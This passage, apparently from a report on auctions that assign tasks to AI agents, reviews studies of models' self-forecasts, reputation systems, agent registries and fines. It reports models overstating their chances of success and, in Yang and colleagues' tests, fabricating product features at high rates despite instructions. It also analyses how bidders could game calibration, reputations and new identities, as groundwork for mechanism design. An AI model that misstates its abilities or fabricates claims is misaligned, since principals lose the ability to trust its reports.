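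The models' decisions were close to rational given their stated beliefs. They accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold, and they were somewhat risk-averse. This is good evidence that the stakes influenced their decisions without correcting their beliefs about their own abilities. In a separate test on 1,140 programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues warned the models that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake, and every model still overestimated its success rate.

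Both tests switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. The contracts also tested only whether models can recognise hard tasks, which isn't enough for an auction. If every bidder finds the same tasks hard, their forecasts don't help the principal choose among them.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

A bidder might judge itself better once it has started work. If so, the principal could ask for an updated forecast before paying for the rest. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy estimated the chance of success at different stages. Before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards it reviewed the finished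 patch, and in one version it was told to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast from finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination from finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
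| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the sample is too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a forecaster gave a task a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a detail it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

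Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. A principal that stopped the work when confidence dropped would have ended attempts that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed. In their own test on longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, so the estimates don't always drift in the same direction.

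Looking for bugs lowered the estimates. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more on bad patches, which suggests that the search found some real information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally on good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated that model much better by rescaling its ordinary forecasts with a simple formula, which cut the calibration error to 0.01 but did not improve discrimination.

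Asking several models for a second opinion would not have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Comparing these results with Fradkin and Krishnan's suggests that a model's confidence falls much less than its success rate as tasks get harder. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 percentage points lower on the harder tasks, but its average forecast was only about 12 points lower. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and tools. Still, this pattern would explain why the same model can look slightly underconfident on one set of tasks and very overconfident on another.

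### Models released since mid-2026

These scores come from models that are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published MarketBench results for newer ones. The closest evidence is in *AgentTime*, where Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how well they had done and how long their work would take.

In a preliminary study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rebuilt programs from their compiled versions and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Sol consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that passed less than half of the hidden tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86 for work that scored 99.5. A principal that chose the program with the higher self-assessment could easily get the worse one. On one very hard task, both models gave themselves around 70, but the real scores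 were 7 and 14.5. The models were judging finished work, however, whereas an auction needs forecasts made in advance.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well newer models forecast their running time on 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. The older models, by contrast, had underestimated their token use. The typical forecast of running time was wrong by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. But the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, and Sol's were too high by a fairly steady factor of three, so a principal could correct much of Sol's error by dividing its forecasts by three.

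Bidders still need self-knowledge as models improve, because principals can give better models harder work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, Claude Opus 5.5 led nine recent models by completing 18.5% of whole tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks but in all five attempts on only 15. For Claude Opus 5.5, the numbers were 47 and 9. On many of these tasks, even a bidder with perfect self-knowledge would have to state a probability of success well away from both 0 and 1.

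Training on outcomes may help, as scoring rules did for single answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether it would eventually complete multi-step tasks in simulated environments, using a quadratic score. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, but a bidder doesn't need to know that before the auction closes.

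### Correcting stated confidence

A principal that can't retrain the bidders can still adjust their claims. In Agora, where models state how confident they are of solving each step of a question, Zhou and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Each model states a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Agora compares the wording of the step with earlier benchmark tasks and finds the group it most resembles.
3. A curve fitted to results from that group rescales the stated number. Agora then sorts the rescaled numbers into ranges and adjusts each range to match observed results.
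4. If reliable feedback is available, such as the result of a software test, a second formula adjusts the number again and learns from each new outcome.

The second formula works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

New log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Agora adjusts α and β a little after each result. With α = 1 and β = −0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.59. The model with the highest score then gets the step:

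Score = confidence^γ − cost weight × cost

The exponent γ is at most 1. Values below 1 reduce the effect of differences between high confidences, so 0.99 has only a small advantage over 0.95.

The correction reduced the calibration error of one Grok model from 0.222 to 0.023. The table shows how it affected the share of correct answers.

| Test | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
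|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA, questions about scientific papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision, mathematics with images | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than using the best model alone on four of the five tests. Zhou and colleagues call this a winner's curse. The correction reversed all four losses, but some of the gains are weaker than they look. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the correction added one correct answer. The MMLU-Pro result depends on giving Agora the true answers as feedback, and without them it scored 70.7%. The largest gain came on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and another at reasoning about it, so choosing between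 them helped a lot.

On SciCode, the corrected auction beat the best single model by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues blame domain shift, since they had fitted the correction to competition programming tasks and SciCode tests scientific code. Domain shift could also make a correction harmful. One fitted to Fradkin and Krishnan's tasks would slightly raise Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts, which were already 37 points too high on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest falling back on the strongest model when tasks differ in this way, or requiring a larger lead before switching away from it.

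### Whether bidders could exploit the correction

Agora's models had nothing to gain from winning, so its tests don't show how well a correction would work against strategic bidders. If the correction is fixed and known, a strategic bidder can choose a claim that the principal will correct to the bidder's true chance of success. Suppose the principal reads 0.9 as 0.6 and pays by the outcome-based rule. A bidder with a 0.6 chance should then claim 0.9, and the principal still learns the truth. But an honest bidder with a 0.9 chance suffers, because the principal reads its claim as 0.6.

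Correcting each bidder's claims separately can even make the fixed-fee auction in the running example select the right bidder, although all three bidders claim to be certain. If past results lead the principal to read these claims as 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9, and it knows the bidders' costs, it correctly hires bidder 3. But its estimates then come from track records alone. The principal asked for claims to learn about the task at hand, and they no longer contain any information about it.

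Bidders can also manipulate a correction that the principal keeps updating. A bidder could claim a 0.5 chance of success on a series of small tasks and complete 80% of them, until the principal reads its 0.5 as 0.8. It could then claim 0.5 on a valuable task where its real chance is 0.3. With a fee of 150 for success and a cost of 30, it would expect to gain 15 from winning. Under the outcome-based rule, with bidder 3 as its closest rival, it would expect to lose 96. The correction is therefore most open to abuse where failure carries no fine. Even with fines, a bidder may want to misreport in one auction to influence how the principal reads its later reports, and the proof that honesty is optimal covers only a single auction.

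Giving the record to the bidder instead, as Fradkin and Krishnan did with their cards, avoids this problem as long as the principal doesn't also use the record to adjust bids. The bidder can use the record to improve its estimate, and the payment still depends on the number it reports. A strategic bidder gains nothing by distorting a record that only it will use. However, an overconfident bidder can ignore the record.

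## Reputation as a check on claims

Reputation in a task auction is a record of past work that affects who gets future work. It gives the principal an estimate of a bidder's reliability that doesn't depend on the bidder's own claims. This estimate helps against sincere overconfidence as well as lies, even if the bidder ignores its record. Reputation can also deter exaggeration, because a bidder that exaggerates now risks losing work later, but this only affects bidders or operators that care about future income.

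### When future work outweighs a lie

Suppose a principal hires a bidder that promises careful work and pays it 100 per job, however the job turns out. Careful work costs the bidder 80 and careless work costs 20. The bidder earns 20 per job by keeping its promise, and breaking it once earns an extra 60. If the principal notices, it never hires the bidder again.

Let δ be what one unit of profit on the next job is worth today. It is below 1 because later income is worth less than immediate income, and because the next job may never come. An honest bidder's future work is then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … times its profit per job, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) times that profit. A lie puts this value at risk, so honesty pays when

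Detection chance × profit per job × δ/(1 − δ) > one-time gain from lying

The same inequality decides whether it pays to lie on every job until caught. The table applies it to the example.

| δ | Value of future work | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 380 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1,980 | 0.03 |

The less future work a bidder expects, the harder it is to deter from making false claims, and one that rarely comes back may be impossible to deter. Raising the profit per job also helps, because if the principal pushes prices down to cost, bidders have no future profit to lose.

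These figures assume that honest bidders never look dishonest, but honest work sometimes fails. Suppose careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 50%, and the principal drops any bidder after a single failure. Carelessness raises the chance of losing future work from 0.1 to 0.5, and only this increase of 0.4 deters it. The risk of wrongful exclusion also reduces the value of future work, from 380 to 131 when δ = 0.95. Carelessness therefore costs 0.4 × 131 = 52 on average, less than the 60 it saves.

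The principal could wait for better evidence by reviewing each bidder after ten jobs and dropping those with six or fewer successes. This would wrongly exclude only about 1% of careful bidders and catch 83% of careless ones. But a careless bidder saves 60 on every job until the review. At δ = 0.95 those savings are worth 482, while the bidder's expected loss of future work is about 192. At δ = 0.99, being careless on all ten jobs is no longer profitable, but a bidder that reaches seven successes early can be careless on the remaining jobs without being dropped. Slow ratings cause the same problem. If a flaw in a program takes months to appear, the bidder can sell a lot of flawed work in the meantime.

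### Putting the record into the auction

In 1993, Yeon-Koo Che analysed auctions in which firms bid on both price and quality. In a scoring auction, the principal announces how many points each level of quality is worth, and the bid with the most points after subtracting its price wins. In one version, the winner only has to match the score of the best losing bid. Che found that a principal that wants to pay less should give quality fewer points than it is worth to the principal, because this reduces the profits of the most efficient firms.

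Che assumed that the winner delivers the quality it offers. With AI bidders that is the point in doubt, so the principal can take quality from the record instead and ask only for a price:

Score = 210 × recorded success rate − price

If the three bidders in the running example have accurate records and ask for their true costs, their scores equal their expected net values, so bidder 3 wins with 129 against bidder 2's 110. Bidder 3 is paid 79, the price at which its score would equal bidder 2's. Its profit is 19, the same as its expected profit under the outcome-based rule, but here it pays no fine if it fails. As in any second-price auction, asking for its true cost is optimal.

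Bidder 3 receives 79 even if it fails, so only the effect on its record gives it a reason to succeed. If the record covers the last 100 jobs, a failure lowers it by 0.01 and costs the bidder 2.1 on each of its next 100 wins, a loss worth about 40 today at δ = 0.95. If the record covers only ten jobs, a failure costs 21 on each of the next ten wins, or about 160 today. The shorter record therefore deters failure more strongly, but it estimates the bidder's success rate less accurately, with a typical error of 0.09 rather than 0.03 for a bidder like this one. A principal could keep both records, using the long one to choose bidders and the short one to decide bonuses.

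When an auction relies on bidders' average past scores, a bidder without a record can't win unless the principal gives it a starting score or some trial jobs. An average also hides how well a bidder's experience fits the current task. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assigns tasks to GPT-4 agents by a score that combines reputation with how well an agent's listed skills match the task and how busy it is.

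### Asking agents about one another

One principal may have seen a bidder do ten jobs and another fifty. Pooling their observations gives a better estimate of how well the bidder performs, but the agents that hold this information may also be competing for the job.

In the mechanism that Ramchurn and colleagues propose, every agent reports its own cost and how likely it thinks each agent, including itself, is to succeed. The principal combines the reports on each agent into a single trust score, for example with a weighted average. It can give more weight to reports from agents whose standards resemble its own. The task goes to the agent with the highest value × trust − cost.

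In their example of why the outcome-based payment no longer works, two agents with no costs compete for a task worth 1, and trust is the plain average of both agents' reports.

| | Report on agent 1 | Report on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| From agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should win. But if agent 1 claims that agent 2 has no chance, trust in agent 2 falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. To calculate agent 1's payment, the principal ignores agent 1's reports, which leaves only agent 2's modest report of 0.6 about itself. Agent 1 then expects to earn 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly.

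Ramchurn and colleagues remove the reason to disparage a rival by making the losers' payoffs depend on the result too. Each loser receives the task's value minus the winner's reported cost if the task succeeds, and owes the winner's cost if it fails. The winner receives the task's value on success and bears its own cost. The principal also charges every agent a fee that doesn't depend on that agent's own report. Every agent then gains most when the best agent gets the job.

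With a fee of 0.6, each agent in the example receives 0.4 after a success and pays 0.6 after a failure. If the chosen agent has a 0.8 chance of success, each agent expects to gain 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.4 of the expected value of 0.8. If some agents might have only a 0.3 chance, the principal has to cut the fee to 0.3 to keep them from expecting a loss. It could then owe the two agents a combined 1.0 on average for a task with an expected value of 0.8. Ramchurn and colleagues show that tying each agent's fee to the other agents' reports can reduce these payments.

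The scheme also requires losing agents to pay when another agent fails. An operator might accept this inside one company, where payments are bookkeeping entries, but competing firms seem unlikely to agree to it. The proof assumes that each agent treats the others' reports as true when it judges a rival's chances. Without this assumption, honesty is optimal only if the others are honest too.

### How bidders escape their records

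The deterrence condition fails when there is no future work to lose. If everyone knows which job is the last, a bidder has no reputational reason to be honest on it. Its behavior on the last job then can't depend on what happened in the second-to-last job, so it has no reputational reason to be honest there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. In practice the end date is usually uncertain, which δ reflects, but an operator that plans to retire an agent next week knows more about that date than the principal does.

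A bidder can also escape a bad record by registering under a new name. Getting caught in a lie then costs it only the difference between what the old name would have earned and what the new one will earn. With the earlier numbers and δ = 0.95, suppose a new name earns nothing for five jobs and 20 per job after that. Starting over costs 86, so the chance of detection must exceed 0.70, instead of 0.16, to deter the lie. If newcomers earn the full profit at once, even certain detection doesn't deter it.

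In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that communities can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment at first, and proved that no other arrangement does much better when names are free. In the example, a detection chance of one half requires all newcomers, including honest ones, to do eight jobs without profit. Entry fees avoid this mistreatment but shut out participants that can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick also considered free names that nobody can replace, which for AI agents would mean tying each name to an identified operator.

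*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business. The agent can serve that business for a fee, or exploit it and then start again. In the paper's numerical analysis, cheating is usually profitable in fewer situations if the agent must then start from zero than if it keeps its name with a lower rating. A market therefore deters cheating less if it lets a cheat keep most of a long record.

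In their model, a better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more value to a well-regarded agent. Suppose the agent earns a fee of 6% on the value it handles and could take 70% by cheating. Cheating gains it an extra 64%, while the future fees it gives up are worth 54% if δ is 0.9 and 114% if δ is 0.95. Each additional client therefore increases the temptation when δ is 0.9 and reduces it when δ is 0.95, provided that cheating always loses the agent its business, as Gatta and colleagues assume. If clients noticed only half the time, the expected loss at a δ of 0.95 would be 57%, less than the 64% gain, so cheating would be profitable.

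An agent can exploit this by building a good record on small jobs and cheating on a large one. The obvious protection is to limit the size of the job. If future work is worth 380 and the detection chance is one half, the principal shouldn't give the bidder any job on which it could gain more than 190 by cheating. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that software turning a reputation score directly into a payment decision has no such limit. Gatta and colleagues find that even an honest agent's best level of effort falls as its rating rises, because it has less left to gain, although the best level rises with the length of its record.

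All of this depends on accurate ratings. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that average ratings on a large online labor market rose over the years without a matching improvement in the work. Employers felt bad about harming workers, and as high ratings became normal, an ordinary rating did more harm. Employers were more critical in private feedback, but those scores also began to rise once the platform published them in aggregate. In the deterrence condition, inflation lowers the detection chance because poor work and good work get nearly the same rating. It is unclear whether AI agents that rate each other would be as lenient.

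### Records of software that changes

An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name, whereas a person's skills change slowly. A record of 0.9 earned with an expensive model then no longer describes the agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that evidence about an agent should lose weight with age, and that a change of version should cancel earlier evidence and trigger new checks.

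If releasing a new version of an agent clears its record, an operator can escape bad ratings with a trivial update. The principal could instead cancel only the favorable evidence and keep the failures on the operator's account until the new version has a good record of its own. The principal also has to detect that the version has changed, which is difficult if it only sees the agent's answers.

If an operator runs a thousand copies of an agent under one name, the shared record grows quickly, which helps the principal, but one careless copy barely affects the average. If each copy has its own name, the operator can drop the ones with bad records and advertise the lucky ones. Among 1,000 copies with a true success rate of 0.5, about one will complete its first ten jobs without a failure. Because new names are easy to create, an operator can also enter one auction several times.

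### Agent registries in use

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, makes it possible to check some of these worries against real data. One registry records identities, another stores client feedback, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so someone can buy a name along with its history.

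In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and feedback records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also reports little activity in that registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
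|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and at least one working service address. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so by opening another wallet. Reviewers also used incompatible scales, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars where others entered a rating.

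Manipulation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and most agents have very few ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect ones to reach 90, but the median agent needs only one. On Base, adding that rating costs a fraction of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. The average also has no sensible limits. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single extreme negative value could reduce the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero.

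The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source, a test that would also flag a company that openly runs many rating programs. Not all the flagged reviews were favorable. Among agents that also had other feedback, they raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The lack of evidence for transactions is harder to dismiss. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents there use.

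A principal that fed these scores into a scoring auction would invite manipulation. In the running example, raising a record from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 84 credits per job. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying feedback to a verified payment or task. They also want the cost of influencing a score to grow with the value that depends on it. A company that keeps its own records of its own jobs avoids most of these problems, but it knows less about newcomers.

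### A penalty based on complaints

A platform usually can't tell from a single complaint, even a genuine one, whether a seller lied or was honest but unlucky. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* and tested it on language models that write product listings. The models knew some of a product's true features and could add others to attract buyers. Fabrication is the share of added features that the product didn't have.

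Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated features at rates between 63% and 80%, even when explicitly told to list only genuine ones. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, and only a warning about complaints and penalties made a large difference. It cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B still fabricated at rates of 81% and 72%. All four are older models, and part of the pressure came from the prompt, which in one version said that the model's only objective was to beat its competitors. When other models acted as buyers, they preferred a listing with one invented feature to the honest version at least 80% of the time.

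The penalty, called CARP, reduces a seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, according to its complaint rate D:

Penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and complaint rates up to the tolerance τ carry no penalty. Satisfied buyers complain by mistake about 5% of the time in the base case, and Yang and colleagues set τ at 7.5%, so an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. A seller with a reputation of 0.8 and a complaint rate of 17.5% loses 0.39 × c.

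The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for a complaint above the tolerance is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a seller with no reputation. But the platform can't measure how much scrutiny declines, so Yang and colleagues had to assume a value.

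In each simulation, 30 sellers competed over five rounds, and buyers favored sellers with better reputations. The table shows how much of its sales an honest seller kept under each rule.

| Rule | Honest seller's sales |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Constant penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| Average that favors recent complaints | 96% |
| Average over the full history | 96% |
| Penalty once accumulated complaints cross a threshold | 96% |
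| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

CARP also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and lost honest sales. Part of the benefit to buyers comes from liars making fewer sales, rather than from a drop in lying.

The tolerance band leaves room for some lying. A calculating seller would fabricate just enough to bring its complaints up to τ. If misled buyers complain with probability d, satisfied ones with probability e, and τ is e × (1 + m), this level is

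Undetected fabrication = m × e / (d − e)

The formula assumes that the lies reach every buyer. Yang and colleagues estimate that such a seller would cause harm of 0.023 in the base case, on a scale where 1 means every buyer is misled. The harm rises to 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if 20% of satisfied buyers complain. As d falls toward τ, the penalty stops working because even a seller that fabricates everything looks honest. Models that Yang and colleagues told to exploit the band fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost their reputations, but still caused harm of 0.24 to 0.35.

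The platform must also know how often satisfied buyers complain. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if enough sellers are nearly honest. In a market where most sellers behave like the models in these tests, the estimate would be too high, so the platform would tolerate too many complaints. In a task auction, the principal could instead derive its tolerance for failures from the bid. A bidder that claims a 0.9 chance of success can be expected to fail about 10% of the time, so only a failure rate well above that should hurt its reputation.

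### Whether a lost reputation changes the next claim

The deterrence condition assumes that a bidder connects its lost income with its lie. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing four versions of the market, with 30 sellers over six rounds:

| Version | Penalty | Note to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | None | General advice to review its listing |
| C | CARP | General advice to review its listing |
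| D | CARP | Reputation and sales fell after its last change |

Sellers in all four versions could see their own star rating and sales, and knew that sales depended on reputation. Their instructions didn't say that fabrication would lower their reputation. The general advice in B and C was about as long as the note in D and arrived in the same rounds.

The penalty alone had little effect on fabrication. Fabrication in C was about the same as in B, and B differed from A by at most 0.04. Fabrication in D was lower than in B by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, the two open models, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the two closed models. These figures come from a version in which the note stayed in place after the first drop in reputation. When the note appeared only in the round after a drop, sellers became honest, recovered their reputations, and then started fabricating again.

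Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, but the note included advice to the seller to reverse its last change because it was hurting the seller. The persistent version added a warning that bringing the change back would reduce its sales again. A model that simply follows instructions would behave the same way. A fifth version, with the note but no penalty, would have helped separate the two explanations.

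Explaining the rule in advance was less effective. When the prompt stated in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers, the models often gave this as a reason to drop a claim, but fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note. The practical lesson for a principal is to send bidders feedback soon after a failure, naming the claim that proved false. Operators that want to keep winning work have a reason to pass this feedback on to their agents, unless they plan to change names.

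## Fines, deposits and limited liability

When a bidder has no future work to lose, a fine can deter it from making a false promise but reputation can't, because the fine costs it money on the job it is bidding for. But the principal has to be able to collect the fine, and an AI agent may own nothing.

### Fines, deposits and held payments

A fine for non-delivery is an amount the bidder owes if it doesn't complete the task. Commercial contracts often fix this amount in advance as liquidated damages, which are an estimate of what the failure will cost the buyer. Courts in common-law countries generally enforce a reasonable estimate but not a sum meant as punishment. The principal still has to collect the money afterwards from a party that may have spent it or disappeared. A deposit avoids this problem because the bidder hands over the money before it starts and gets it back if it delivers.

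The principal can also hold back payment until it accepts the work. A bidder that fails then loses only what it spent on the attempt, which for an AI agent may be only a few cents. The fixed fee for success in the running example already worked this way, and all three bidders still claimed they were certain to succeed.

### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a false promise earns a bidder more than honesty would, and the principal detects the lie with some probability and then collects a fine. Lying doesn't pay if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain:

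Fine ≥ gain from the false promise / chance of detection

The careless worker in the reputation example saved 60 per job. If the principal detects half of all careless jobs, it needs a fine of 120 to deter carelessness. If it detects only a tenth, perhaps because the worker knows how to fool the verifier, it needs a fine of 600. The required fine doesn't depend on the worker's future income, so it works even on a last job.

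The gain from cheating depends on what the bidder would otherwise do. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) derives how large a deposit should be when sellers can attach one, called a truth warrant, to an advertising claim and a buyer who proves the claim false wins it. The paper sets the deposit above the seller's entire profit on a falsely advertised product, so that a cheat who is always caught loses money. A smaller deposit can be enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. In the paper's experiment, a cheat could sell a product that cost 2 for 12, lose a deposit of 8 and still make 2, but an honest seller made 6.

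Principals can often see that a job failed but not whether the bidder lied. A fine for failure then deters carelessness only to the extent that carelessness makes failure more likely. With the earlier failure rates of 10% for careful work and 50% for careless work, carelessness raises the probability of failure by 0.4, so the fine has to be at least 60/0.4 = 150.

Under the condition, a principal can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily only if the fine can be collected. A court might refuse to enforce a fine of 600 on a job that pays 100, and the bidder may not have 600. If the bidder can lose at most 100, the principal has to detect at least 60% of careless jobs, however large the fine in the contract is.

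### What a cap on losses does

Limited liability means that there is a cap on what a bidder can lose. Under the outcome-based rule, bidder 1 can win the task worth 210 by claiming to be certain of success. It then receives 81 if it succeeds and owes 129 if it fails. If the principal can collect at most L, and the attempt costs 30, bidder 1 expects

0.5 × 81 − 0.5 × L − 30 = 10.5 − 0.5L

So the lie breaks even when the principal can collect 21 and is profitable when it can collect less. The table shows the results when bidder 1 lies and wins.

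| Most the principal can collect | Bidder 1's expected payoff | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | −54 | 129 |
| 60 | −19.5 | 94.5 |
| 21 | 0 | 75 |
| 0 | 10.5 | 64.5 |

The cap removes the principal's insurance as well as the deterrent. When the principal can collect nothing, it averages 64.5 from bidder 1, compared with 99 from an honest bidder 3.

A cap on fines most benefits the bidders that are most likely to fail. If the principal can collect only 20, bidder 1 avoids 109 of its fine half the time, which saves it 54.5 on average. Bidder 3 avoids 90 a tenth of the time, which saves it 9 on average. Bidder 2 never fails, so it saves nothing.

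The principal can't simply set the deposit at 21, because this figure depends on bidder 1's cost and success probability, which the principal doesn't know. The required deposit also rises as cheaper computation lowers the cost of attempts. If bidder 1's attempts were free, its true net value would be 105, still below bidder 3's 129, but bidder 1 would profit from lying whenever the principal could collect less than 81.

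### Human contractors with little to lose

Economists had already studied this problem in auctions among people and firms. Spulber (1990), in *Auctions and Contract Enforcement*, showed that an auction cannot choose between bidders if the penalty for default is low enough. As Lamping's *The Value of Information in Auctions with Default Risk* (2007) summarises the result, everyone bids the highest value the contract could have and defaults unless that value materialises. This closely resembles the fixed-fee auction in which every bidder claims certainty.

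In Waehrer's *A model of auction contracts with liquidated damages* (1995), the winner can cancel the deal by paying damages or giving up a deposit. Low penalties again lead to more aggressive bids and more defaults. But if the two sides can renegotiate, a larger deposit generally doesn't benefit the seller, and it hurts a seller that has some bargaining power and learns something about the winner. A large deposit therefore may not raise the payoff of a principal that is known to renegotiate after a failure.

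Whether penalties favor reliable bidders depends on whether everyone faces the same penalty. In Lamping's model, a contract is worth the same to every bidder that carries it out, but some are more likely to default for reasons they can't control. If the contract is worth 100 and the penalty is 10, a bidder with a 90% chance of delivering can afford to offer 98.9, while one with a 50% chance can offer only 90. The more reliable bidder wins, and would win even if the penalty were tiny. When penalties differ between bidders, as in other models that Lamping discusses, those with the least to lose bid most aggressively. This is a good argument for collecting the same deposit from everyone in advance, but it doesn't show that tiny deposits are enough for task auctions, where bidders' costs also differ.

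Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, modelled construction firms that are equally efficient but have different amounts of money. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost 60 or 140. In a second-price auction, a firm with assets of at least 40 bids the average cost of 100, because it can cover its loss if the project costs 140. A firm with assets of 10 bids 70, because it gains 10 if the cost is 60 and goes bankrupt, losing only its 10, if the cost is 140. A firm with no assets bids 60.

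The auction therefore picks the poorest firm. If the two lowest bids are 60 and 70, the buyer pays 70 half the time. The other half of the time, it has to finance the work itself for 140 and bear the bankruptcy costs. It pays at least 105 on average, more than it would have paid a solvent firm. Inviting more bidders makes this outcome more likely. If a fifth of all firms are short of money, the chance that at least one of them bids is 36% with two bidders and 89% with ten.

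Calveras and colleagues report that more than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion. They also describe a 1996 auction of radio licences in which the US government let the winners delay payment. The bids totalled about $10 billion, and many winners defaulted. These cases fit the theory, but they don't show how many failures resulted from deliberate gambling on a bid.

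Italian public works provide better evidence of what low bids cost the buyer. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, separated the effects of first-price auctions from other changes by using differences in when the auctions were introduced. The auctions lowered winning prices, but renegotiation after the award used up at least half of the savings. Checking whether the lowest bid was credible kept performance from getting worse, but it also cut the initial savings by a third and delayed the award. An automatic check of an AI bidder might be faster, but it would need information about the bidder that isn't in the bid.

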